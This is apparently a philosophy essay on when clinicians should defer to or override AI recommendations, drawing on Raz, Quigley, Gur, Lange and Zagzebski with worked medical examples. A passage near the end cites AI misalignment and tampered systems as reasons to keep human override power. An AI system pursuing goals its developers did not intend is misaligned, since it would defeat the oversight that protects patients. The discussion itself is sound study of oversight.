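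Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing unusual facts. But he insisted on judging their exceptions by the same standard as the formula, and wrote of the clinician that "we can check up on him actuarially." If people who override the formula because they say they have seen a broken leg are usually wrong, they should stop overriding it, however convincing each case seemed.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl later warned, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. This could happen even to someone with good evidence. Suppose a colleague of Glotz's predicts that he will stay at home whenever he seems busy. Over 100 Fridays he seems busy on 20, and he stays at home on 6 of those, compared with 4 of the other 80. He is therefore six times as likely to miss the film when he seems busy, but by overriding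 the table on those 20 Fridays, she corrects a wrong prediction 6 times and replaces a right one 14 times. When he seems busy, she has good reason to be less sure that he will go, but not to predict that he won't, because he still goes more often than not.

Some people reject judging such decisions by averages at all. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending just because 80 per cent of delinquents from similar homes do. Allport thought the pattern of the delinquent's own life determined his chances. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this kind that if every patient were unique, clinicians could not learn from their past patients either. Hill's reply seems right about what clinicians can know. A clinician may believe that something about a patient makes him different, but she needs experience of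 other patients to know what difference it makes.

Recht worries that choosing an average score largely settles the contest in advance. If people agree to count successes over many cases, the rule with the most successes wins, and statisticians are good at finding that rule. Hospitals still have reason to count successes, since each one is a patient who got the right drug, but they also have reason to be careful about what goes into the score. A count of correct prescriptions doesn't measure whether clinicians are losing their skills, which Recht lists among the harms of relying on algorithms.

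### The charge of rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of rule worship. They defended moral rules because following them does good, and then told people to follow them even when breaking them would do more good. Quigley suggests that Raz is open to the same charge. Raz seems committed to saying that you should defer to an almost infallible authority even if God has told you it is making one of its rare mistakes.

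The exception for clear mistakes handles this case easily. Someone who has God's word that a recommendation is wrong never objects to a correct one, so *f* is zero and overriding always gives a better result. The charge holds against anyone who refuses even this exception. The charge is harder to answer in the case of the bedridden patient, whose clinician has worked out that 350 mg is far too much but is forbidden by the narrow policy to act on that conclusion.

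Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, places Raz's theory among views on which people achieve a goal more fully by not aiming at it directly. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban keeps out well-behaved dogs and lets in a pet bear. A perfect judge of animals would never do worse by deciding case by case, but real waiters would make mistakes and waste time arguing with dog owners. The restaurant may therefore be better off with the ban, despite its errors.

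Rocchè also draws on Derek Parfit, who thought that a person could act wrongly without deserving blame. Parfit's example is a mother who helps her own child when she could have helped a stranger more. If only the total good matters, she has acted wrongly, but out of a love that it would have been wrong for her to lose. The example seems to fit the clinician only partly, because the clinician could simply not give the drug, while the mother can't stop loving her child at will.

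In another of Parfit's examples, which fits better, someone who wants a person dead will easily come to believe, falsely, that the death would be for the best. It is therefore better if people are strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that killing would do good. Few would call this rule worship, because the disposition protects people from acting on false beliefs that seem true to them. The clinician has no such motive, but she too has to decide whether to trust a belief that seems true to her. Smart's charge doesn't fit her, because it is about people who know they are facing an exception, and she only believes that she is. If she is like the broad reviewer, only 30 of her 125 past objections were right.

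The narrow reviewer may still find her policy hard to follow. Rocchè points out that people who obey authorities on Raz's grounds remember that the method is imperfect, so they have to act against their own sense of what is right, knowing that it will sometimes be correct. The narrow reviewer leaves 40 of the 50 errors in place. A clinician who follows her policy will sometimes give a drug she believes is wrong and later learn that she was right.

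This reply to Smart depends on the clinician's record, which may vary with the kind of objection. The broad reviewer's 125 objections include quick disagreements along with any that followed an hour's work. If the hospital looked separately at those that followed an hour's work and found that clinicians who were still certain were right nine times out of ten, it would have no reason based on accuracy to forbid them to act. It could still refuse to pay for an hour on every patient. But the clinician with the bedridden patient has already spent the hour, and making her give 350 mg anyway would be rule worship.

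## The objection from suspicious cases, and obedience as a habit

A clinician who overrides only clear mistakes rejects a recommendation if it is absurd and otherwise follows it. In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley argues against leaving people with only these two responses, although his examples concern governments. He grants that some errors are too obvious to need deliberation, and that others are too well hidden for ordinary people to find. But many fall in between. He calls a directive suspicious if it is not obviously wrong but is troubling enough to make someone want to think or learn more. A gentamicin dose of 3,500 mg is absurd, and the bedridden patient's 350 mg looks normal, but 600 mg is suspicious. It may be an error, or the patient may weigh 120 kg. Quigley thinks that in such cases people should neither obey automatically nor refuse on sight.

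### Signs of error that non-experts can see

In the first of Quigley's cases, a government fighting a pandemic divides its territory into districts and restricts travel between them. It grants waivers slowly and reluctantly, because selfish people would exploit them if they were easy to get. These policies are reasonable. A woman has a relative in another district who is seriously ill with an unrelated condition and cannot get proper care there. She could help without sacrificing much, but only by breaking the rule. She is no expert on epidemics and has found no mistake in the policy, yet Quigley expects most people to feel that she should go.

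The woman has private information about one application of the rule, which Quigley calls accidental expertise. Raz's pharmacologist knows in advance that she is an expert on drugs, but the woman could not have known that she would be better placed than the government to judge this journey until her relative fell ill.

Quigley then supposes that the two live a few streets apart, on either side of a district boundary. Officials had to draw the line somewhere and may have had good reasons for putting it roughly there, but those reasons hardly bear on whether she should walk round the corner. If the relative lives further away, and she would have to stop for petrol and spend a night in a hotel, the answer is less obvious. She would have to judge how much risk the journey adds, and an exception for clear mistakes doesn't let her act on that judgment.

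The second case, a real one, began in early 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that masks were useful for medical staff and for people who knew or suspected they were infected, but not for everyone else. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical training, argued in the *New York Times* that the advice was inconsistent. Medical staff wore masks whether or not they were infected, so it made little sense to say masks would do nothing for other people. A fear of shortages explained the advice better. The CDC changed its position that April.

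Anyone could have seen this inconsistency without knowing any virology. Quigley thinks a person with a weak immune system would have done better to reason for herself about masks, and that she might well have known this. But he adds that the CDC's failure over masks was not a good reason to distrust what it later said about vaccines, because the inconsistency was a sign of error only in its advice on masks.

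### Emergencies and restricted domains

Quigley finds that Raz's other limits on authority, such as his exception for emergencies, do not help much with these cases. If an emergency is a situation that the law did not foresee, the exception does not cover pandemic rules. If it is a crisis with no time to think, it usually calls for obedience, as when a flight attendant gives orders after a plane crash. A third kind of emergency is an order so terrible that it destroys the authority of whoever gave it. Quigley imagines a pilot ordered to bomb a city late in a war that his side has largely won. His commanders argue that the raid will save lives by ending the war sooner. The pilot may doubt this, but to know whether the exception applies, he would have to judge whether the force is proportionate, which soldiers normally leave to their commanders.

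A defender of Raz could say instead that authority never extended to the bad cases. Raz later wrote that an authority's domain does not include any area in which people can know that it fails the conditions for legitimacy. If "can know" means "can see at once", this restates the exception for clear mistakes. If it means "can find out by inquiring", people have to inquire before they know whether a directive binds them. While they inquire, they may consider any reason, because they have not yet established that anyone has the authority to exclude it. They cannot look into every directive, so they would look into the suspicious ones. Exclusion would then apply only to trivial directives and to those that nobody had thought to question. Quigley calls this "already an account of habituation in all but name."

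### How sure to be before disobeying

Quigley suggests that people should disobey only when their confidence that disobeying is best passes a threshold. Someone who is only 51 per cent sure should comply, and she might disobey only above 75 per cent. The right threshold depends on the stakes and on how competent and self-aware she is. Raz's argument against leaning towards an authority doesn't rule out this compromise, because people in suspicious cases have extra information. On Quigley's view, a person who disobeys only when an error is self-evident has set her threshold at 100 per cent, which is suitable for children at most.

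The 75 per cent figure is only an illustration, but it would be exactly right if rejecting a correct directive did three times as much harm as following a wrong one, assuming that her alternative is correct whenever the directive is wrong. A three in four chance of preventing some harm would then balance a one in four chance of causing three times as much. With penicillin and a possible allergy, following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does 20 times as much, the clinician should switch drugs once she thinks there is about a 5 per cent chance that the system is wrong.

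A high threshold could also correct for overconfidence. If clinicians who say they are 75 per cent sure turn out to be right half the time, their 75 per cent is really 50. A hospital can check this in its records, but the woman deciding whether to visit her relative has no such records.

### The cowboy and the herd

Quigley agrees with Raz that people cannot deliberate about every directive. He proposes that they obey out of habit, by which he means a trainable disposition that works without conscious thought but can be interrupted by unusual circumstances. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a cowboy rides beside a herd on a familiar path. The cattle know the way, so the cowboy leaves them alone. If something spooks them, he takes control until they are back on the path. Similarly, most commuters think about their route to work only when they see roadworks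 ahead.

Once something has interrupted the habit, a person may consider every reason and act on any of them, which Raz does not allow. Quigley illustrates the difference with an office worker who may go home early if his work is done, though his colleagues frown on people who do it often. To save himself trouble, he has decided never to deliberate about it. One lunchtime, while discussing this policy, he takes that day as an example and realises it would be ideal, since he has nothing left to do and hasn't left early for months. If his rule excludes those reasons, he may think about them but not act on them, so he must stay at his desk. Quigley finds this bizarre, because the rule was meant to spare him the effort of deliberating and he has already deliberated.

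The clinician who has already spent an hour on the bedridden patient's kidneys is in a similar position. But her rule also protects patients from her errors of judgement, so she needs both to have reached a conclusion and to be sure enough of it.

### Gur's soldier and driver

Gur (2018) reaches a similar view in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* through a different argument, which he first made in a 2007 article. Vassiliou (2022), in *The Normativity of Law*, sets out the two cases it is based on. In one, a soldier receives an order to shell an insurgent hideout where many civilians live. In the other, a driver has to break the speed limit to get a badly injured person to hospital in time.

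Raz's defenders could say that the order has no authority, or that it does not exclude the soldier's concern for the civilians. Gur uses Raz's own theses against both replies. Across all his orders, the army may well judge targets better than the soldier does, which is enough to give the order authority under the normal justification thesis. Under the dependence thesis, commanders should base their orders on reasons that include sparing civilians, so the order replaces that reason too. The soldier could bring it back into his decision only by judging its strength, which should not matter if the order excludes it.

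Gur's solution is a settled disposition to comply, which strong enough reasons can override. He thinks that people who live under a reasonably just legal system have reason to acquire it, because they misjudge their own cases in predictable ways, such as favouring their own interests and giving too little weight to the distant future. The disposition pushes them back towards compliance. Unlike Quigley's habit, which stops people from deliberating until something unusual happens, it still inclines them to comply while they deliberate. Gur accepts that it will sometimes make people obey when the reasons slightly favour disobeying. He also objects that the normal justification thesis compares only treating directives as binding with following one's reasons directly, when a disposition of this kind might do better than either.

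Vassiliou replies that Gur describes a method for making decisions, while Raz offers a theory of what people ought to do. Spaak (2020), in *Review of Noam Gur, Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, draws much the same distinction. It affects how much the soldier's case proves, because a single wrong answer counts heavily against a theory of what people ought to do. Every method of deciding goes wrong sometimes, so it is fairer to compare methods by which goes wrong least. Vassiliou suggests that a follower of Raz could accept that the soldier should obey, if soldiers who second-guess their targets would cause more civilian deaths in the long run.

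An override policy is a general method, so the soldier's case gives a hospital a reason to reject preemption only if similar cases are common enough, or bad enough, to change the overall result.

### Adams's defence of exclusion

Adams replies differently in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, keeping exclusion but rejecting Raz's account of it. Raz thinks exclusionary reasons are reasons not to act on certain motives. Adams thinks they disqualify some considerations from counting towards a particular kind of choice. A vegetarian can agree that a burger is tasty, but its taste doesn't count for her, and making it tastier would not change that. If she were starving, its taste might count.

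The soldier's act fits two descriptions, "obey the command" and "commit a heinous act". Ordinarily he treats the choice as whether to obey, and he does not count the risk to civilians because his commanders have dealt with it. He should disobey when that risk is serious enough to outweigh the importance of acting as a soldier on this occasion. Adams argues that the soldier need only look out for exceptions, not weigh the risk every time. Modern armies train soldiers to recognise and refuse illegal orders.

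This explains how an excluded reason can sometimes win. But the soldier still has to judge how strong that reason is once something has alerted him, so Adams seems to have conceded Gur's main point and ended up close to Quigley's position.

His defence also gives the clinician less support than it gives the soldier. Adams is most convincing about roles, such as that of a teacher, for whom excluding her feelings about students is part of grading fairly. The clinician excludes her own judgement only because the system is usually better, which makes her more like Raz's tired investor, Ann. Adams regards such exclusions as marginal because they disappear when the circumstances change. If the clinician became more accurate than the system, she would no longer have a reason to exclude her judgement.

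### Who decides what is suspicious?

Defenders of Raz can object to both Quigley and Gur that people will be suspicious of whatever they would rather not do. The woman near the district boundary wants to see her relative, and thousands of people near other boundaries want to see theirs. Gur thinks a large part of the case for having laws is that they resist this kind of bias, and he returns to the point in *Legal Rules as a Bias-Counteracting Device* (2023). Barbara Levenbook explains in her Jotwell review of his book that he thinks laws are less prone to bias partly because they are general and made in advance.

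Quigley answers that if people are too biased to apply a confidence threshold, they are also too biased to judge where they are experts, which Raz needs them to do. This seems only partly right. A pharmacologist can establish her expertise once, from her training and record, before she has a particular drug in mind, whereas the woman has to decide whether her case is suspicious when she already knows which answer she wants.

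The clinician could be biased in either direction. She may dislike being corrected by software and so become suspicious too easily. But accepting the recommendation is quicker, and probably easier to defend if the patient does badly, which gives her a motive to overlook signs of a mistake.

The broad reviewer's record could show whether her suspicions are worth following. Suppose the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and she reviews only the 100 of its 1,000 recommendations that strike her as odd. At her usual rates, she fixes 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations she reviews and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones. If 25 of the 100 are wrong, she fixes 15 and spoils 7 or 8. If her suspicions are unrelated to actual errors, only about 5 are wrong, and she fixes 3 and spoils 9 or 10. So a sign of error is worth her attention if more than one in seven of the recommendations that show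 it are wrong.

### Habit and preemption with exceptions

Much of what Quigley wants could fit into Raz's theory as further exceptions. The woman's knowledge of her relative's needs resembles the new evidence that lets people ignore an arbitrator's award. A system that contradicts itself may have broken down, which makes it a little like the drunken arbitrator. Quigley himself says that habit and exclusion lead to different behaviour only in suspicious cases, and that people who start to deliberate and find that they know too little should defer. Psarras (2025), in *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law*, stresses that Gur's dispositional model is incompatible with preemption. The theories may be incompatible, but an observer usually couldn't tell from the clinician's behaviour which one she followed.

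An exception for signs of error and Quigley's proposal differ in what she may do after she has stopped to think. Suppose she notices the 600 mg dose, checks the patient's weight and finds that it is 120 kg. Under the exception, she now gives the drug, because the patient's weight explains the dose. Under Quigley's proposal, she may act on any reason, including her long-held opinion that the system recommends gentamicin too often. This lets her correct more errors, but it also allows the double counting and reliance on weaker judgement that preemption prevented, limited only by the confidence threshold.

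A hospital can also write exceptions down, teach them, and check afterwards whether its staff followed them. This is harder with a habit, because nobody can specify its boundaries in advance.

### A triage rating that changes overnight

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department on Monday evening with chest pain. An AI system rates how urgently patients need a doctor, and it recommends that he see one within ten minutes. He feels better and leaves before seeing a doctor. On Tuesday he comes back with the same pain and the same readings, and the system recommends a two-hour wait. The triage nurse is less accurate than the system, and a two-hour wait is common enough that it would not normally seem odd to her, but she was also on duty on Monday and remembers him.

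If nothing relevant has changed, the two ratings cannot both be right. Suppose again that the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Before she remembers Monday's rating, the nurse should think there is a 1 in 20 chance that Tuesday's is wrong. Afterwards, if she has no reason to trust one day's rating more than the other's, she should put the chance at about 1 in 2. The contradiction does not show which rating is wrong, so she has not found a clear mistake, and a nurse who overrode only clear mistakes would send the patient to the waiting room. But a 1 in 2 chance of error easily justifies stopping to think.

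She might find an explanation. Perhaps a blood test from Monday came back normal after he left. Perhaps his score is almost exactly on the line between two categories, and a slightly slower pulse moved him across it. Neither rating would then be far wrong, as with the woman who lives beside the district boundary. Or perhaps someone has set the system to recommend longer waits when the department is full. The rating would then reflect a shortage of doctors, as the mask advice seems to have reflected a shortage of masks, and would be little evidence about his heart.

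If she finds nothing, the odds are still about even, well short of 75 per cent. But a needless urgent rating makes other patients wait a little longer, while a mistaken two-hour wait could kill him, so she should get a doctor now. The threshold has to be much lower here, which Quigley allows for by tying it to the stakes.

The nurse noticed the contradiction only because she worked both evenings. The CDC published its advice, so anyone could compare its parts, but the triage system gives each rating to whoever is on duty. A different nurse on Tuesday would have seen an ordinary recommendation and followed it. The cowboy can see when his cattle bolt, but a clinician sees no such sign that the bedridden patient's dose is wrong. A clinician with Quigley's habit would therefore give him the 350 mg, just as one who followed Raz would.

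Fluent output could remove some of the signals people get. A struggling junior doctor may hesitate or leave gaps in her notes. If a language model writes the same assured paragraph whether its recommendation is right or wrong, the nurse can't tell from its tone which it is. Without better signs, about 5 of the 100 recommendations that seem odd to her will be wrong, and she would do better not to stop for the odd ones. Asking the system why the man's rating changed might not help either. If it could defend either rating equally well, its explanation is no evidence for Tuesday's rating, though it might easily reassure her.

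Habits also grow stronger with use. Quigley expects that under a good government people will have less cause to stop and think, so their habit of obedience will become more stable, and he counts this as a benefit. That stability could be dangerous with a system that rarely errs and gives little warning when it does. After 500 sound ratings, the nurse may miss a sign that would have stopped her in her first week. Quigley recognises that a habit of obedience can become too entrenched and tells people to take care, but it is hard to see how someone who obeys without thinking would notice this in herself.

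## The view that AI output is evidence to be weighed

On a rival view, the triage nurse should treat a recommendation as evidence, much like a blood test. She adds it to everything else she knows, weighs it according to the system's record, and does whatever the total supports. She would be less likely to obey unthinkingly, because she would never regard a recommendation as something to obey. Philosophers call this a total evidence view. It allows her to override a recommendation whenever her other evidence outweighs it, even if the mistake is not clear.

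### From weights to a threshold

Perry shows that weighing is close to Raz's theory. Raz's second-order reasons are reasons to act, or not to act, on other reasons. Perry generalises this to include any reason to give another reason more or less weight than it seems to have. An exclusionary reason is then the special case in which the weight is zero. On this view, a clinician who halves the weight of her own opinion and one who ignores it are both discounting their opinions, to different degrees.

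In arguing against partial discounting, Raz assumed that people could not tell which of their disagreements were more likely to be justified. Suppose the clinician has to choose between two antibiotics, one of which is right. The system picks the right one 95 per cent of the time, she picks it 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 140 times, and the system will be right in 95 of those. If she knows only the two success rates, the evidence favours the system in every disagreement, and she should never override it.

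She may be much surer about some cases than others, though. Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time when she feels certain. In 1,000 such cases, she and the system would disagree about 59 times, and she would be right in about 50 of them. When they disagree, she is more likely to be right if her accuracy at that level of confidence is above the system's 95 per cent. She has to choose one drug or the other, so careful weighing gives her a confidence threshold for overriding the system. The threshold would be higher if the cases that seem obvious to her are also easy for the system, which might then be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

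Perry also proposes a threshold, in discussing what he calls epistemic limitations on authority. His epistemic threshold is how strongly someone must believe that the authority has made a mistake before she should stop deferring. Below it, the authority's judgement replaces hers completely. Perry gives no figure. At the lowest threshold she would defer only when she had no opinion of her own, and at the highest she would defer however sure she was. The right threshold depends on the person, the authority and the type of situation. It may be worth setting it higher than accuracy alone would suggest, because a low threshold means spending more time on scrutiny. Quigley's confidence threshold, proposed 34 years later, is much the same idea.

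As with Thayer's rule for judges, the threshold depends only on how sure the clinician is that there is a mistake, not on how hard the mistake was to find. A clinician who spent an hour working on the bedridden patient's dose could therefore become sure enough to pass it.

Perry finds thresholds like this in courts that review the decisions of specialist tribunals. A judge may think a decision is wrong but let it stand because it is reasonable. Perry argues that such a judge must mean that she thinks the tribunal made a mistake but sees a real chance that she is wrong herself. Courts demand more or less of a tribunal depending on the subject, and they may substitute their own view where they know the subject better than the tribunal does. A hospital could similarly let an infection specialist override an AI recommendation with less confidence than a first-year doctor would need.

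### Lange's rule

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the total evidence view to AI. He accepts that some systems may be epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. But he thinks letting their outputs replace the user's own reasons is more dangerous than letting a human expert's judgment do so.

Any expert may miss something that a non-expert knows. Lange expects people to forget this when a system has a superb record, and to assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. He also thinks its failures are harder to detect, because AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt, and because people who get most of their information through such systems may have nothing to check them against. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons and accepts a colleague's verdict can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's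 reasoning, whereas an opaque system may give her only an output.

The complaint about bare outputs is weaker when a system explains its answer, provided the explanation describes what actually produced that answer. The worry about false assumptions seems right, but weighing the output as evidence does not remove it. A clinician who wrongly assumes the system had been told which medicine the patient had stopped taking will see no need to give that fact further weight.

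Lange's remedy is to treat an output as a contributory reason, which joins the user's own reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if

- the case lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees; or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

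Otherwise, the user defers.

That last instruction is surprising in a theory about weighing. When none of the four grounds applies and the clinician simply reads the chart differently, her reading never prevails under Lange's rule, just as it never prevails under Raz's. If it were a contributory reason, it would sometimes be strong enough to prevail. The grounds also resemble limits that Raz accepted. Using a system tested only on adults for a child is like exceeding an authority's jurisdiction, and the unrecorded medicine is like the new evidence that frees the parties from an arbitrator's award. So on the question of which recommendations to override, Lange's rule is very nearly preemption with exceptions. His later abstract, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, is closer to weighing because it makes the weight of an output proportional to the system's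 demonstrated reliability.

Weighing the system's output as evidence would leave the clinician with more doubt than the rule does when she complies. In the example of the two antibiotics, she should follow the system if she knows only its record and her own, but she should be 68 per cent confident that it is right, because it is right in only 95 of their 140 disagreements. If its recommendation replaced her own view, she would be 95 per cent confident. She gives the same drug either way, but greater doubt gives her more reason to order another test in the morning.

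Weighing would also let less reliable people outvote the system. Suppose a colleague, who is also right 90 per cent of the time, independently reviews the case and agrees with the clinician. If all three make unrelated errors, the two doctors will oppose the system together in about 50 of 1,000 cases and be right in about 40 of those. Lange's rule does not count their agreement, because neither doctor is as reliable as the system. This may be wise, since doctors who trained together and read the same chart will often make the same mistake.

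The rule also has a gap, because none of the four grounds plainly covers the 3,500 mg dose of gentamicin. The patient is an ordinary adult, the system has no history of such errors, nobody else has looked at the case, and everything relevant was in the chart. Taken literally, the rule requires the clinician to defer. The best fix is probably to count the hospital's dosing guide as a comparably reliable source that disagrees.

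### Which grounds can a clinician check?

A clinician at the bedside can often easily check whether a case is outside the system's field and whether the system lacked some piece of evidence. A date of birth is enough when the patient is a child, but other mismatches are harder to spot. The bedridden patient is an adult with a common infection, and the clinician would have to know how few patients with wasted muscles the system had been tested on to recognize that he was outside its field.

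His case might still fall under the ground of missing evidence. If nobody recorded his muscle loss, the clinician can see something that the system could not have used. It is easy to check whether a fact is in the chart, but working out how it affects the dose may mean redoing much of the system's reasoning. As a shortcut, Lange suggests giving the system the new fact and asking for an updated assessment. This works better for a stopped medicine than for a nurse's impression that a patient looks worse than his numbers.

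Nobody can see a recurring error in a single recommendation. To find one, the hospital has to compare many recommendations with what happened to the patients. It needs good records for this, because a clinician relying on memory will mostly remember the dramatic failures. It doesn't need to redo the system's reasoning.

A second opinion spares the clinician the reasoning only by passing it to another person or system. If the hospital wants to know about every disagreement, it has to pay for a second opinion on every case. A second AI system might be cheap, but if both systems were trained on similar data, they may agree because they share an error. Lange requires a system to give its users a way to tell when a reason not to defer to it applies. In 2025 he thought that few systems would easily meet his requirements, though he says narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing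 come close.

### The reply from preemption

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies Raz's track-record argument to beliefs. She argues that if someone is more likely than you to find the truth about some matter, that person's belief should replace your own reasons. She allows that an object such as a GPS device can be authoritative, so an authoritative recommendation need not come from a person.

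Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not this argument for it, points out that when you disagree with an expert you have a third option, suspending judgement, which gives up the chance of being right but avoids being wrong. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that you will do best to suspend it when the expert does. But she grants that people who care more about avoiding false beliefs than about having true ones may reasonably suspend judgement more often. The clinician can sometimes do something similar by waiting for a test result, though eventually she has to choose a drug.

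Zagzebski also notes that frequent disagreement undermines the case for deferring at all. Her example is a church member who decides that the church is wrong about one doctrine after another, which gives her less and less reason to think it a better judge than she is. Likewise, a clinician who believes she is right to override a third of the system's recommendations cannot also believe that the system is right 95 per cent of the time.

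The argument from track records does not by itself explain why anyone may reject an absurd statement. In her 2012 book, Zagzebski says that if a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, the absurdity can defeat your belief that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann objects in *Preemptive Authority* that this brings back the reasons the doctor's judgement was supposed to exclude. If those reasons have no weight, they cannot count against the doctor.

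Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* explains preemption differently. When a layperson learns what an expert believes, she gains a reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she can. This undercuts her evidence, so she should no longer rely on it directly. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that they are under a red light. However vividly red they look, he can no longer use their appearance to judge their colour or to doubt what he heard about the light. He would have grounds to doubt it if he learned that his informant had lied. In the same way, a layperson can still use evidence against a source after her own evidence on the question has been undercut.

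Grundmann also lets people use evidence from outside the expert's field, such as what other experts think, whether the statement contradicts itself, and what other disciplines imply. A patient can reject advice to take 4,000 pills an hour without knowing any pharmacology, because he would have heard if doctors prescribed such quantities. In the case of the 3,500 mg dose, the clinician seemed to be relying on the danger of a high dose, which the system should already have considered. She can instead use the evidence that other doctors never give so much.

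Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community, who knew nothing about what other doctors prescribed, might be rational to accept the advice about the 4,000 pills. Part of his defence is that true statements can also seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but in studies about 85 per cent of people do not switch. Experts are especially likely to seem wrong to laypeople when they say something new. If an AI system found a better treatment than any doctor knew, it would contradict the dosing guide and every colleague, so the evidence that justifies rejecting 3,500 mg would also lead the clinician to reject the better treatment.

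*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* raises a different objection, that some qualified forms of preemption cannot explain how a layperson and an authority could rationally keep disagreeing. If a preemptionist accepts that they cannot rationally do so, then a clinician who studies a complete chart and still disagrees with the AI system is irrational just for keeping her opinion. Raz's theory is milder because it limits only what she may do.

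### Expertise and coordination

All these philosophers are discussing cases where people defer to a source because it is likely to be right. Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, calls this epistemic authority. He contrasts it with decisionist authority, which people accept for reasons that do not depend on the decision being correct, such as coordination or a fair procedure. People who recognise an error in an epistemic directive lose their reason to follow it, but they can still have reason to follow a decisionist directive they know is mistaken. In one of his examples, a foreman tells the workers on a large site to put all the steel bars in the south-east corner. A worker who knows that the north-west corner would be better should still use the south-east one, because the purpose of the instruction is to get everyone to use the same place.

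Most AI recommendations, like the one about the antibiotic, are epistemic because they don't serve to coordinate people's actions. Once the clinician knows such a recommendation is wrong, she has no reason to follow it.

Rosen adds that people who follow expert instructions consider their purpose and not only their wording. A patient prescribed a branded drug can buy a generic with the same active ingredient and still be deferring to the doctor. A chef will notice a misprint in a cookbook that a beginner would follow. A clinician who notices a misplaced decimal point is like the chef, which supports correcting the dose and keeping the drug.

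Some recommendations do coordinate people. If a system schedules operating theatres, a surgeon who moves her patient to a better slot may find another team already there. If a system ranks patients for a donated kidney under an agreed procedure, a doctor who is sure it has ranked her patient wrongly should appeal to whoever runs the list and not take the kidney for him in the meantime.

Rosen points out that authority often rests on both grounds. A coach may be both an expert and the person appointed to train an athlete. A triage rating is mixed in the same way, because it estimates how ill the man with chest pain is and gives him a place in a queue that other patients depend on. The contradiction between his two ratings gave the nurse a reason to doubt the estimate. If she had thought only that the department should see people in a different order, she would have had to leave him where he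 was, even if her order was better.

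## The view that humans must keep the power to override whatever the accuracy

A hospital whose AI system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time might decide to remove the override button. At that error rate, even a reviewer who rejects only recommendations that seem absurd spoils about as many prescriptions as she fixes. Many people think the hospital should keep the button anyway, because their reasons for wanting humans to have the power to override don't depend on whether it improves the average result.

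### Reasons other than accuracy

One of these reasons is accountability. A patient who loses his hearing can ask the clinician why she gave him gentamicin, and she may have to defend her decision to a regulator. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't lose a licence for a bad decision. If the clinician had no power to prescribe anything else, she can't be held accountable either. This shows that somebody must have power over the system, though perhaps not over every recommendation. Airlines are accountable for their autopilots, and a hospital could be accountable for its software in the same way.

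People also need to be able to contest decisions. Suppose a system stops a man's disability benefit because he missed a medical assessment while he was in hospital. He needs to reach someone who can hear this and restore the payment. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right partly serves accuracy, since the man has evidence that the system lacked. But even if the decision were correct, he would still have a complaint if nobody would listen to him. An appeals officer could hear him the following week, so people can contest decisions even when the official who first saw the recommendation had no power to override it.

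An override also protects people when a system's track record is a poor guide to its behaviour, as it is after an attacker has tampered with the system or an update has gone wrong. The track record may also be a poor guide if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers intended. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to the British prime minister in which the government's AI Security Institute wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

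The broad reviewer, who works through every case herself, shows how useful the power to override could be. When the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, her overrides do more harm than good. If a bad update made it wrong half the time and her habits stayed the same, she would fix 300 errors in 1,000 cases and spoil only 50 correct recommendations. Even if she didn't know about the update, she would disagree with 350 recommendations in 1,000 instead of 125. The hospital could notice that increase even if she had been following the rules and acting on none of her disagreements. An attacker who altered only a few prescriptions would be much harder to notice.

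The last reason is that some decisions belong to particular people. Raz's independence condition allows for this, and the patient who refuses an antibiotic has a strong claim to decide for himself. The clinician's claim is weaker because she is choosing for someone else, and it is hard to see why a patient should accept a worse drug out of respect for her professional standing. Elected governments have a better claim than the clinician. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, says that elected governments serving the public must shape the future of AI. A voter could agree while thinking that AI systems would make better policy.

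### Power, good reason and blame

People arguing about override often confuse three questions: who has the power to override, when there is good reason to do it, and whom to blame afterwards. Railways treat these questions separately. Any passenger can pull the emergency cord, but the rule is to pull it only in an emergency. A passenger who pulls it because he has missed his stop can expect a fine, while one who mistakes steam for smoke probably won't be fined, even though the train didn't need to stop.

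A hospital could likewise let clinicians override any recommendation at any time, but tell them to do so only when they see a clear mistake or one of a few listed signs of error. Preemption is compatible with this, since people need an exclusionary reason not to do something only when they are able to do it. Thayer's rule for judges has the same structure, because he accepted that courts could strike down statutes and argued only about when they should.

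The clinician who gives the bedridden patient 350 mg has the power to choose another dose, but she has no good reason to use it if nothing she has seen suggests a mistake. She doesn't deserve blame for the patient's deafness merely because she could have prevented it. A colleague who changes the dose on a hunch may save the patient's hearing and still deserve a warning, like Raz's soldier who was right about his order.

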